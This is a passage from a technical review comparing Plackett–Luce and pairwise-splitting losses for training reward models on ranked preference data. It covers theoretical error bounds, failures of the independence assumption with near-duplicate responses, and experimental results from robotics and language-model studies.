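whatever the value of $k$. Choosing the winner of nine items is no better, up to a constant, than choosing the winner of two. If people instead rank the top $m$ items in each list, the number of rounds falls by a factor of $m$. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) proved the same pattern for putting all $n$ items in order.

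A larger list doesn't help when the label identifies only the winner. If the $k$ items are equally good, the list contains $k/2$ times as many items as a pair, but the label compares two particular items only when one of them wins, which happens with probability $2/k$, so the two effects cancel.

In the units used above, a label that names only the best of $K$ responses is worth $2(1-1/K)$ pairs, which is 1.5 for four responses, 1.8 for nine, and always less than 2. The best-of-four labels that Ziegler and colleagues collected are worth 0.375 pairs per response read, less than the 0.5 from ordinary pairs. Ranking the top three of nine responses is worth 5.2 pairs, 2.9 times as much as naming only the best, which is close to the factor of $m=3$ in the theory.

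In the worst case, the items are nearly equal. When one response is far better than the rest, a single pick from nine can rule out the other eight at once. Saha and Gopalan's algorithms also rely on many independent judgments of the same list, whereas reward-model datasets usually have one ranking per prompt.

### Independent comparisons from one request

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives a simpler way to save requests. Its algorithm compares each new behaviour with a fixed reference many times and averages the results. Non-overlapping pairs from one ranking are independent under the Plackett–Luce model, so the algorithm could get $K/2$ independent comparisons from a single ranking of $K/2$ copies of the new behaviour and $K/2$ copies of the reference.

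This reduces the number of requests by a factor proportional to $K$, until one list supplies all the comparisons the algorithm needs. The amount of reading stays the same, because each comparison still uses two items. Wang and colleagues warn that the benefit might be an artifact of the model, since a person who sees several copies of the same two items is unlikely to judge each copy independently.

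### An error bound that improves with length

Lee and colleagues list three earlier error bounds that grow as $K^2$ or $K^3$, including the one by Zhu and colleagues. The error can't actually grow this fast, because anyone who receives a ranking of nine responses can discard seven and use the remaining pair. Taken literally, a factor of $K^3$ would make the error 91 times as large with nine responses as with two.

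Lee and colleagues proved a bound on the error that shrinks as rankings get longer. In their setting, a random prompt arrives in each of $T$ rounds, and an algorithm chooses up to $K$ of $N$ candidate responses for an annotator to rank. The rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, and the reward is linear in $d$ known features. After the last round, a policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. The error is the average true reward lost by not picking the best response.

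Their algorithm, M-AUPO, chooses responses whose relative quality is still uncertain. In the version that uses pairwise splitting, the uncertainty of a list $S$ is

$$u(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\text{pairs }a,b\text{ in }S}\sigma'(\hat r_a-\hat r_b)\,\|\phi_a-\phi_b\|^2_{H^{-1}}.$$

The derivative $\sigma'$ is largest when the current model gives the two responses similar scores. The squared distance is large when the responses differ in ways that earlier rankings, summarized in the matrix $H$, barely covered. M-AUPO starts with the most uncertain pair and adds one response at a time, as long as $u(S)$ does not fall, which avoids checking every possible list.

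If $S_t$ is the list in round $t$, the error is at most of order

$$\frac dT\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}},$$

apart from logarithms and a term that shrinks faster, as $1/T$. When every list has $K$ responses, this becomes

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}.$$

Quadrupling either the length of every list or the number of lists halves the bound. The main term is the same for both losses. For splitting, the theorem formally requires at least $e^{K^2/d}$ rounds. For lists of nine, that is about 11 million rounds with 5 features and two rounds with 2,048 features. This requirement looks like a technical convenience that stronger regularisation could replace.

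### Why the bound shrinks

The proof depends on the fact that $d$ weights contain a limited amount of uncertainty to remove:

1. The policy loses reward only if it misjudges the gap between the best response and the one it picks. The misjudgement is at most the uncertainty about that gap, which is the square root of a quantity like $u$, multiplied by an estimation error of order $\sqrt d$.
2. The best response and the policy's pick are themselves a pair that M-AUPO could have chosen. Since M-AUPO starts with the most uncertain pair and never lets the average fall, this pair is no more uncertain than the chosen list.
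3. A ranking of $K$ responses removes uncertainty in proportion to $K\,u(S_t)$. Over the whole run, the total of these amounts is at most of order $d$, apart from logarithms.
4. The average of $u(S_t)$ is therefore at most about $d/(KT)$. Multiplying its square root by $\sqrt d$ gives $d/\sqrt{KT}$.

Lee and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $d/(K\sqrt T)$. They describe this lower bound as matching the upper bound when every list has $K$ responses, but the formulas differ by a factor of $\sqrt K$. The upper bound allows $K$ times fewer rankings than pairs for the same error, while the lower bound does not rule out $K^2$ times fewer.

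The lower bound looks too low. Its proof bounds the information in each of the annotator's picks by a sum over all the remaining responses, but the softmax gives a weighted average. Using the average would remove a factor of $K$ from the information and raise the lower bound to the order of $d/\sqrt{KT}$, the same as the upper bound. This also agrees with the equivalent number of pairs, which grows in proportion to $K$, not $K^2$. Since $KT$ is the number of responses the annotator reads, longer lists again improve only the constant when that number is fixed.

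### What the experiments measured

Lee and colleagues first tested M-AUPO on artificial data with 5 features, 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses per prompt. With either loss, the error after 200 rounds fell as they raised the maximum list length from 2 to 10. The table compares methods at a maximum length of five, and lower values are better.

| How the method chooses responses | Plackett–Luce loss | Splitting |
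|---|---|---|
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| At random | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Current favourite and one random response | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| DopeWolfe, designed for a single prompt | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Splitting did better than the Plackett–Luce loss in every row. Plackett–Luce is at least as efficient as splitting when estimators minimise their losses completely on a large dataset, but here the program made one small update for each stage or pair and never returned to old rankings. M-AUPO could also compute the uncertainty of each list exactly for splitting, but had to estimate it from only five simulated rankings when it used the Plackett–Luce loss. Lee and colleagues attribute splitting's advantage to this approximation. However, splitting also did slightly better when the program chose responses at random, so the approximation can't be the whole explanation.

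Much of the difference in speed also comes from the simulated rankings. With lists of ten, 200 rounds took 6.9 seconds with the Plackett–Luce loss and 1.3 seconds with splitting. A developer who trains on existing rankings from annotators doesn't need to choose lists, so they wouldn't get this speedup from splitting.

A second set of experiments used 5,000 prompts from Nectar and 5,000 from TREC-DL, a collection of search questions with 100 candidate answers each. A frozen language model with 2 billion parameters supplied 2,048 features per response, and a separate reward model provided the true scores and generated the rankings. The error again fell as the lists got longer. After 20,000 rounds with lists of up to three responses, M-AUPO's error was 0.22 on TREC-DL and 0.17 on Nectar, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for random choice.

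All these experiments held the number of rounds fixed. An annotator would read 2,000 responses in 200 lists of ten but only 400 in 200 pairs, so the results don't show how much reading an annotator would save by ranking longer lists. The experiments also used no human rankings.

M-AUPO did not always choose as many responses as it was allowed, because past a certain point, adding more lowered the list's average uncertainty. When it could choose all seven of Nectar's responses, it chose 4.8 on average. With 100 artificial candidates and a limit of 50, it chose about 19 with the Plackett–Luce loss and 22 with pairwise splitting.

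### Choosing which responses to rank

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* points out that the guarantee for M-AUPO depends on choosing informative lists. In the experiments, though, randomly chosen lists also gave lower errors as they got longer. At a length of five, choosing informative lists still cut the error to about half that of random choice, or less, without any extra reading.

M-AUPO updates its model after every ranking, which is awkward for a developer who sends thousands of prompts to annotators at once. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, developed a method that chooses all the lists in advance. It starts with $L$ prompts, each with $K$ fixed responses, and decides how often to request each ranking. If $A_i$ is a matrix of the feature differences between responses in list $i$, the method finds the frequencies $\pi(i)$ that maximise

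$$\log\det\sum_{i=1}^{L}\pi(i)A_iA_i^\top.$$

The determinant grows when the lists cover more directions in feature space, so the method avoids choosing only lists that differ in the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that maximising the determinant also minimises the uncertainty of the most uncertain list.

In one example, all but one of the $L$ lists vary in the same features, and only the remaining list has information about another feature. Random sampling would select that list for only about one in every $L$ rankings, so its error would grow with $L$, whereas using the optimal frequencies avoids this growth.

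With $d$ features, the optimum never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different lists, however many are available. For 10 features, the limit is 55 lists, which is a large reduction. For the 2,048 features that Lee and colleagues used, it is about 2.1 million, more than most preference datasets contain. The limit also holds only if the features stay fixed, and training a whole reward model changes them.

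A developer who can generate many responses also has to decide which of them to put in each list. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 responses out of 100. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) extended the optimal design to this case with an algorithm called DopeWolfe, which examines only a random sample of the possible lists at each step.

Their guarantee has the same defect as the earlier ones, since the bound on the squared error grows as $K^4$. In their experiments, however, longer lists gave a more accurate final order for the same number of rankings, both with simulated annotators and with existing rankings of search results. DopeWolfe did poorly in Lee and colleagues' tests with many prompts, where it treated each prompt separately, but it slightly beat M-AUPO in the single-prompt case it was designed for.

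Lee and colleagues also describe a version of M-AUPO that chooses the prompt as well as the responses. It builds the best list of responses it can for each available prompt, then requests a ranking of the list with the highest average uncertainty. The bound has the same form but covers the prompt on which the policy does worst instead of the average prompt. They did not test this version.

### What these results assume about human effort

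When a theorem counts rounds, ranking nine responses counts as no more work than comparing two. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings are more informative but require more work from annotators. Thekumparampil and colleagues keep $K$ small because people can't rank many options well.

The amount of reading is a fairer measure of effort than the number of rounds, but it leaves out the work of sorting. Someone who sorts by comparing two responses at a time may need 5 comparisons for four responses and 19 for nine, even with the best method. The resulting rankings are worth only 3.8 and 12.3 independent pairs, respectively. If comparing took most of the time, labeling separate pairs would be more efficient. How much lists save therefore depends on how long reading takes relative to deciding.

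The theory also assumes that people judge equally well whatever the length of the list. If the noise in an annotator's impressions grows by a factor of $c$, the information about nearly equal responses falls by a factor of $c^2$. The limits below show how much worse judgments can get before, for the same amount of reading, longer lists stop being worthwhile.

| Change in format | Gain in information if noise stays the same | Increase in noise that cancels the gain |
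|---|---|---|
| Pairs to lists of four | 92% | 38% |
| Pairs to lists of nine | 174% | 66% |
| Lists of four to lists of nine | 43% | 20% |

A 20% increase in noise is small. For example, an annotator who puts the better of two responses first 73% of the time in a list of four would do so 70% of the time in a list of nine. Lists of four can tolerate a larger increase in noise, and remain worthwhile compared with separate pairs unless that 73% falls below about 67%.

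AI judges may have the same problem. Wu and colleagues trained language models directly on rankings that a frozen reward model produced during training. Without their correction for unreliable rankings, lengthening the lists from two responses to four did not consistently improve results. They suggest that longer lists required finer distinctions, which the reward model made less reliably.

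## When people do not rank as the model assumes

The Plackett–Luce loss makes fullest use of a ranking only if annotators rank as the model assumes. The assumption most open to doubt, which comes from Luce's choice axiom, is that the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is in the list. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It does not matter when annotators compare only two responses, because nothing else is in the list.

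*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that the assumption is false for text, because almost any response has others that say virtually the same thing. In its example, a chatbot guesses someone's favourite pet, and people are evenly split between "dog" and "cat". If "feline" joins the list, a model that scores all three guesses equally predicts that "dog" will win only a third of the time. But dog lovers have no reason to change their pick, so "dog" should still win half the time.

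### One response and two copies of another

Suppose annotators are evenly split between responses A and B, and the list contains B twice in slightly different words. People who prefer A rank it first, people who prefer B rank A last, and nobody ranks A between the two versions of B.

With pairwise splitting, A beats each copy half the time, and each copy beats the other copy half the time. Every pair's loss is lowest when its two scores are equal, so with unlimited rankings the reward model learns a gap of 0.

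For the Plackett–Luce loss, let each copy have a strength of 1 and A a strength of $a$. Then

$$P(A\text{ first})=\frac{a}{a+2},\qquad P(A\text{ last})=\frac{2}{a+2}\cdot\frac{1}{a+1}.$$

Each happens half the time, so the best fit maximises

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{a}{a+2}+\tfrac12\log\frac{2}{(a+2)(a+1)}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2a^2+a-2=0$, so $a=0.78$ and A's score is $\log 0.78$, or about 0.25 below B's. The model predicts that A beats B 44% of the time instead of 50%. Letting annotators mark the two copies as tied doesn't help, because adding up the probabilities of the two possible orders gives the same equation.

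The gap appears because Plackett–Luce treats a ranking and its reversal differently. When all three scores are equal, the loss pushes A's score up by 2/3 if A comes first and down by 5/6 if A comes last, so the score falls. Splitting pushes it up by 1 or down by 1, and these cancel. Under splitting, reversing every ranking in a dataset flips the sign of every score. Reversing the rankings in this example leaves the data unchanged, so any loss with that symmetry gives a gap of 0.

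The error depends on the type of label and grows with the number of copies. The table gives A's fitted score minus B's.

| Loss | Two copies of B | Eight copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a full ranking | 0 | 0 |
| Plackett–Luce on a full ranking | −0.25 | −0.85 |
| Top-choice label | +0.69 | +2.08 |

Top-choice labels have a larger bias in the opposite direction. The copies split B's supporters, so A wins half the time and each copy wins only a quarter of the time. With full rankings, Plackett–Luce gets the order right unless opinion is fairly close. With two copies, it wrongly scores A below B if between 50% and 56% of people prefer A. With eight copies, that range extends to 67%.

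### When the less popular response gets the higher score

Xu and colleagues tested the top-choice case with a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. It picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether the list contained one GPT-4 response or three.

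The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs and another on 800 lists of four, each with one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4. The model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. The model trained on lists did so in fewer than half, and tended to score the less popular GPT-3.5 responses higher.

If the short answer wins 30% of the time against one informative answer, independence implies it should win 12.5% of the time against three. It still won about 30%, while each informative answer won about 23%. The loss is therefore lowest when the short answer scores 0.25 higher than each informative answer.

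A better policy can make this worse. Suppose there are two kinds of response, and those of the same kind are interchangeable. Xu and colleagues' analysis implies that the popular kind gets the higher score only if the share of people who prefer it exceeds its average share of the places in lists that contain both kinds. If a policy writes the popular kind 80% of the time, that threshold is 66% for lists of four. Best-of-four labelling often uses four samples from one policy, which could easily include near-duplicates.

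Xu and colleagues suggest converting such choices into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. Conversion wouldn't correct this error if the label names only the winner, because pairing the short answer with each informative one gives it 30 wins for every 23 losses, which is the same wrong gap. Annotators would have to rank the whole list. If they ranked the three informative answers next to each other, splitting would correctly put the short answer 0.85 below them, while Plackett–Luce would put it 1.37 below.

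The annotators' instructions created the two camps, so the experiment shows how the loss handles such data but not how often human annotators produce it.

### Splitting is not immune either

Duplicates can also distort the scores under splitting when people's preferences don't fit a single set of scores. Suppose 50% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A and 20% rank them C, A, B. A wins an average of 1.2 comparisons per ranking and B wins 1.1, so the Bradley–Terry fit scores A 0.14 above B. Adding a copy of C raises A's average to 1.7 wins and B's to 1.9, because B beats C more often than A does. The fit then scores B 0.21 above A, although 70% of annotators still prefer A to B.

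*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that duplicate responses can change the scores fitted by the standard pairwise method. The scores depend on each response's average win rate, and duplicating a response gives it more weight in its opponents' averages. Voting theorists require a good voting rule to be unaffected by copies of a candidate. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this criterion in 1987, and OpenAssistant used his voting method to merge rankings.

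Their remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset, as measured, for instance, by the distance between text embeddings. In a case study with one prompt and language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard reward model's scores much more than the weighted version's. A developer who collects rankings of lists can also save reading time by removing near-duplicates before anyone reads them.

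### Careless order at the bottom

An annotator who has found the best response may not care much about the order of the rest. Take three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and −1. Suppose annotators pick the best one as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, then order the other two at random. With unlimited rankings, the losses give these gaps:

| Loss | Best to middle | Middle to worst |
|---|---|---|
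| True gap | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Splitting | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Plackett–Luce, first pick only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both losses shrink the reward gap between lower-ranked responses, and Plackett–Luce shrinks it more because it gives more weight to the last places. Using only the careful picks removes the bias, but developers rarely know at which rank annotators stop choosing carefully. Cutting the ranking too early discards real information and increases exposure to near-duplicates.

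The nearest test comes from Tang and Feng, who trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on ranked lists of five responses. They used a ranking loss, described below, that kept only the top one, two, three or four places; keeping four fixes the whole order. The trained policies won 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the lower places didn't clearly help or hurt. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to judge. However, a reward model produced the rankings, so the test measures the effect of ranking responses of similar quality, not the effect of human fatigue.

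### Errors shared across a sitting

The independent errors in the Plackett–Luce model cover an annotator who misreads one response, but not one who favours long responses all afternoon.

Suppose response A is long, B is medium and C is short. Half the time, people favour length and rank them A, B, C. The other half, they favour brevity and rank them C, B, A. Every response wins half its comparisons, so pairwise splitting scores all three equally. Plackett–Luce scores B 0.35 above the others, because coming last lowers the scores of A and C more than coming first raises them. This preference for the compromise comes from the assumption that people pick the best response first, then the best of the rest, though a developer might like the result. If the model assumed instead that people pick the worst response first, B would score 0.35 below the others.

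If rankings are biased in the same direction in every sitting, a reward model trained with either loss learns that bias, and more rankings from the same people won't correct it. A bias that varies between sittings still makes the data less informative, because rankings from one sitting are then correlated, like the pairs within one ranking. Spreading each annotator's work over more sittings and using more annotators would help with either loss.

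### Do pair-trained scores predict four-way choices?

A reward model trained on pairs can also predict choices from longer lists by applying the Plackett–Luce formula to its scores. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such predictions are calibrated, meaning that responses given a 70% chance of being best are best 70% of the time.

They took the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. For each prompt, they converted the four scores into probabilities, sorted all the probabilities into ten bins, and measured the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of correct responses in each bin. The weighted average of these gaps is the expected calibration error. (The paper's appendix prints the conversion with raw scores, where the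 Plackett–Luce model needs their exponentials.)

Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but ranking the models by calibration did not give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that one small error can ruin a response in the last two categories, so a model's confidence is a less reliable sign of whether the response is correct.

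This is weak evidence about independence because RewardBench 2 records which response is correct, not which one people would pick, and the study doesn't compare these models with any trained on lists. Good calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee good calibration on lists, as Thies and colleagues prove in general. In the example with two copies of B, a model that correctly predicts 50% for every pair gives A a 33% chance of coming first, but the true chance is 50%.

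Their other experiments used real rankings, including 170 people's rankings of six German political parties and 602 film rankings derived from star ratings. Separate classifiers for each pair of items predicted the pairs well. When the researchers fitted one Plackett–Luce score per item to those predictions, calibration became poor, even for pairs. Models trained on the full rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss were generally poorly calibrated too. Part of the problem may therefore be the assumption, shared by the Bradley–Terry model, that one score per item can explain everyone's choices.

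### Preferences that are almost certain

Another weakness appears when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, and no one has compared A with B. In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, one trained model puts the first probability at 99.99% and another at 98.01%. Both are within a percentage point of the data. But the first model's score gap between A and C is 9.2 and the second's is 3.9, so they predict that A will beat B 99.5% and 50% of the time, respectively. (The paper gives 96% for the first figure, but its own formula yields 99.5%.)

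Xu and Kankanhalli prove that Plackett–Luce with three or more items is less sensitive than Bradley–Terry. They measure sensitivity by the area of the region where a small change in one probability causes a change more than $M$ times as large in another. For $M=2$, the area is 0.074 for Bradley–Terry and less than 0.042 for Plackett–Luce, and the Plackett–Luce area shrinks as lists get longer.

However, the theorem measures how one pair's probability affects another pair's under Bradley–Terry, but how one whole ranking's probability affects another's under Plackett–Luce. Pairs inside a Plackett–Luce ranking follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so two reward models with the scores above would disagree about A and B just as much if they had been trained on rankings. Lists help mainly because annotators who see all three responses compare A with B directly, and splitting a ranking into pairs also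 uses that comparison.

Their experiment uses only pairs, so it doesn't test the theorem's comparison. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds, fixing one preference at 99% and varying another from 0 to 100%. The model's preference on the pair missing from the data went from near 0% to near 100% with fairly small changes in the training data, though not always where the theory predicted.

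### A loss that allows for wrong rankings

Wu and colleagues modify the Plackett–Luce loss to allow for unreliable rankings. Their loss mixes the annotator's order with the order that would give the highest loss:

$$L_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{PL}}(\text{annotator's order})+\rho\,L_{\text{PL}}(\text{worst order}).$$

The worst order sorts the responses from the lowest score to the highest, so it can be found without trying every order. In the worked example with scores of 2, 0, 1 and −1, the annotator's order has a loss of 1.975 and the worst order has a loss of 7.161. With $\rho=0.05$, the robust loss is 2.234.

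The second term grows as the scores spread out, so it discourages wide gaps. With two responses and $\rho=0.05$, the best gap is the same as if the label were replaced with a probability of 0.95. The term should also limit the extreme scores behind Xu and Kankanhalli's example, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

They trained language models directly on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses after corrupting some of the rankings. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model's order matches the clean ranking and 0 if the two are unrelated.

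| Training rankings | Chosen–rejected pairs | Plackett–Luce | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Lower response moved to first in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Lower response moved to first in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Swapping close neighbours did little harm because it reverses only one of the six pairs. Moving a response to first place reverses up to three, and it ruined training when it happened in every list. The robust loss helped most there, but with $\rho=0.10$ its score fell to 0.076, below that of the ordinary loss. The gains at realistic noise levels are small enough to be due to chance. The first column uses chosen–rejected comparisons instead of all six pairs, so it doesn't represent pairwise splitting.

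### Models based on order alone

Tang and Feng replace the Plackett–Luce model. Their framework accepts many models of choice, and the one that did best, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the responses, not how far apart they are in quality. It assumes that each prompt has a true order of responses and that the chance of picking a response is multiplied by $\phi$ for each response ranked above it. With $\phi=0.5$ and three responses, the chances of picking the first, second and third are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

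This model drops the independence assumption. The best response beats the worst by 2 to 1 when they are alone and by 4 to 1 when a third response lies between them. But the model still mishandles near-duplicates. If A is the best response, its chance of being picked falls from 67% against one copy of B to 57% against two, although the second copy should make no difference. A nested logit model, which allows similar items to have correlated errors, is designed for near-duplicates. Tang and Feng mention it but don't test it.

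One loss for top-choice labels sums $\sigma(r_i-r_b)$ over the rejected responses, where $b$ is the winner, and multiplies the sum by a weight that is larger for prompts with clearer preferences. Before weighting, each pair contributes at most 1 to the loss. If the model scores a rejected response 5 points above the winner, that pair's gradient with respect to each score has magnitude 0.007 before weighting, compared with 0.993 under Bradley–Terry. The model therefore learns little from a label that strongly contradicts its scores, whether the label is wrong or correct.

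The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The last three methods used the top two places in ranked lists of five responses for training.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Preference Optimization, one pair per list | 40.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| The same loss, all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
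| Plackett–Luce | 47.7% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| Mallows-RMJ | 53.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% |

Part of Mallows-RMJ's lead on AlpacaEval comes from longer answers. After correction for length, Mallows-RMJ scored 42.0%, Plackett–Luce 40.1% and the one-pair method 41.2%. Without the correction, Mallows-RMJ reached 48.7% even when it learned from single pairs, where the independence assumption has no effect. Much of its advantage must therefore come from the bounded loss or the prompt weights.

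These policies learned from a reward model's rankings, so the results don't show that people rank as Mallows-RMJ assumes. Like the smoothed versions of NDCG, this loss provides little information about the size of the score gaps, which is a further drawback when training a separate reward model.

### Which loss is safer

| Departure from the model | Safer choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates in a full ranking | Splitting | Derivation only |
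| Near-duplicates with a top-choice label | Remove the duplicates, or collect pairs or full rankings | Derivation and one experiment with simulated annotators |
| Careless order at the bottom | Splitting, or either loss cut off after the careful picks | Derivation; no clear effect in policy training |
| Opposite leanings in different sittings | Splitting | Derivation only |
| Bad response wrongly ranked first | Plackett–Luce, perhaps the robust version | Limits on the gradient; policy training favours the robust version under severe corruption |
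| Almost certain preferences | No clear difference between the losses | Theory only |

Pairwise splitting looks like the safer default for full rankings, because it does only slightly worse than the Plackett–Luce loss when the Plackett–Luce model holds. None of the experiments looked for these failures in reward models trained with each loss on the same human rankings.

Developers can check whether their data fit the Plackett–Luce model by training only the final layer of the reward model on the same rankings, once with the pairwise loss and once with the Plackett–Luce loss. If annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model and the final layer can represent their preferences, both fits approach the same scores as the data grow. A difference larger than sampling error would mean that at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

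## Measured differences between reward models

In theory, the Plackett–Luce loss has a small advantage over pairwise splitting if people rank responses as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, and splitting has the advantage in several cases where they don't. Only experiments can show which effect is larger for a real reward model, and few good ones have been done.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

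A fair comparison changes only the loss. Both reward models start from the same base model, train on the same rankings and see each ranking the same number of times. With pairwise splitting, all the pairs from a ranking have to stay in one batch, or the experiment will partly measure the effect of shuffling. Each loss also needs its own learning rate, chosen with the same number of trials, because a rate that suits one loss may make the other perform worse. If one loss uses numerical grades and the other uses only the order, the experiment compares two kinds of label as well as two losses.

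The test set also has to be large. According to the rough estimate given earlier, splitting rankings of nine responses might lower a reward model's accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. Suppose the two reward models disagree on 10% of $n$ test pairs. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$, so a difference of 0.4 points is twice its standard error only when $n$ reaches 25,000. Results also vary with the random seed used in training, so each loss needs several runs.

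The experiments described so far fall well short of this. InstructGPT's developers published no figures for shuffled pairs, LiPO trained policies without a separate reward model, and the tests of M-AUPO used simulated rankings and a frozen language model.

### Robots trained on ranked images

The closest match is a robotics paper, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, in which Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. The reward model took an image of the scene as input and scored how close the task was to completion.

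In each round, the arm made one attempt at the task. The program then drew four groups of three, four or five images at random from all those recorded so far, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the images in each group by progress. The reward model trained on all the rankings collected so far, either with the Plackett–Luce loss or by splitting each ranking into pairs, and the policy trained on the reward model's scores. A run lasted 182 rounds and collected 728 rankings.

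The table shows the final policy's success rate, averaged over five random seeds with 20 attempts each. For comparison, it includes policies trained on four separate pairs per round, on pairs labelled by the older two-step method RL-VLM-F, and on the simulator's own reward.

| Training signal | Open drawer | Close door | Press button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, 3 images | 74% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
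| Plackett–Luce, 4 images | 86% | 48% | 41% | 58% |
| Plackett–Luce, 5 images | 81% | 54% | 26% | 54% |
| Splitting, 3 images | 83% | 44% | 36% | 54% |
| Splitting, 4 images | 84% | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| Splitting, 5 images | 89% | 47% | 7% | 48% |
| Separate pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |
| RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% | 53% |
| Simulator's reward | 86% | 100% | 88% | 91% |

Plackett–Luce did better than splitting in three of the nine matched comparisons and worse in six. The only difference with a p-value below 0.05 was for pressing the button with five images, where Plackett–Luce scored 26% and splitting scored 7% (p = 0.045). If the two losses were equally good and the tests were independent, at least one of the nine p-values would fall below 0.05 about 37% of the time. The Holm correction for multiple tests raised the p-value of 0.045 to 0.405.

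Across all 45 matched pairs of runs in the published results for each seed, Plackett–Luce averaged 1.7 percentage points below splitting. If we treat the pairs as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12 points worse to 9 points better for Plackett–Luce. The experiment therefore rules out a very large difference in either direction but couldn't detect a modest one. With only five seeds and typical variation between runs, a single comparison would need a gap of about 44 points to be significant.

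The abstract makes the results sound better for Plackett–Luce than they are. Its claim that the method trains policies "as effectively as" the pairwise ones is reasonable, though the data can't establish that they are equal. It also says that at least one Plackett–Luce ranking size matches or outperforms the other methods in every environment, which compares the best of three Plackett–Luce settings with the alternatives. Splitting also had three settings, and its best scored 89%, 52% and 45%, against 86%, 54% and 41% for Plackett–Luce. The best Plackett–Luce setting did match the simulator's own reward on the drawer task, as the abstract says, but separate pairs, RL-VLM-F and splitting with five images all scored higher than its 86%.

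In the discussion, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs take the button result as evidence that keeping the full ranking can help. They advise caution, but even a cautious version of this claim is hard to defend because splitting did better on average. In a smaller test with one ranking of three images per round, splitting was again slightly ahead, 55% to 49%. Each method failed completely on at least one seed.

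The study also doesn't quite use the same rankings for both losses. The images come from the policy's own attempts, so two runs that start with the same seed soon collect different images and rankings. This is a fair way to compare complete training procedures, but it adds a lot of noise to a comparison of losses. Saving the rankings from a few runs, training both reward models on them and testing each on held-out rankings would take less compute and be far more precise.

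### Language models on rankings of four

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which different people or criteria rank the same responses differently, and includes a comparison using text. Its method assumes that each ranking comes from one of several groups, fits a separate Plackett–Luce model to each group, and infers during training which group each ranking belongs to.

For one test, they ranked UltraFeedback's lists of four responses separately by each of GPT-4's four criteria, giving four groups of rankings. They kept only prompts where the criteria led to different orders, leaving 3,612 rankings for training and 452 for testing. The base model was Qwen-3-0.6B, with a small set of extra weights for each group. As in LiPO, there was no separate reward model, but they did measure how well the trained model put pairs of responses in the right order, which is what a reward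 model is supposed to do.

They then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.0 ± 2.9% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 71.6 ± 2.7% |
| No extra generated responses | 70.7 ± 2.6% |
| One model instead of four | 65.5 ± 1.8% |

The ranges are standard deviations over three seeds. Plackett–Luce scored 3.4 points higher than pairwise splitting, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. The gap was largest for instruction-following (6.5 points) and smallest for truthfulness (1.3 points).

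Even if the lead is real, it may not carry over to an ordinary reward model. This method has to infer which criterion produced each ranking, and a whole ranking gives much more evidence of this than a pair does. In Li and colleagues' experiment with artificial data, models trained on pairs alone did no better than random guessing at distinguishing three or four groups. If the split version assigned each pair to a group separately, it would have had the same problem. Some of the 3.4 points may therefore come from sorting the rankings into groups more accurately, which would not help a developer who trains one reward model on everyone's rankings.

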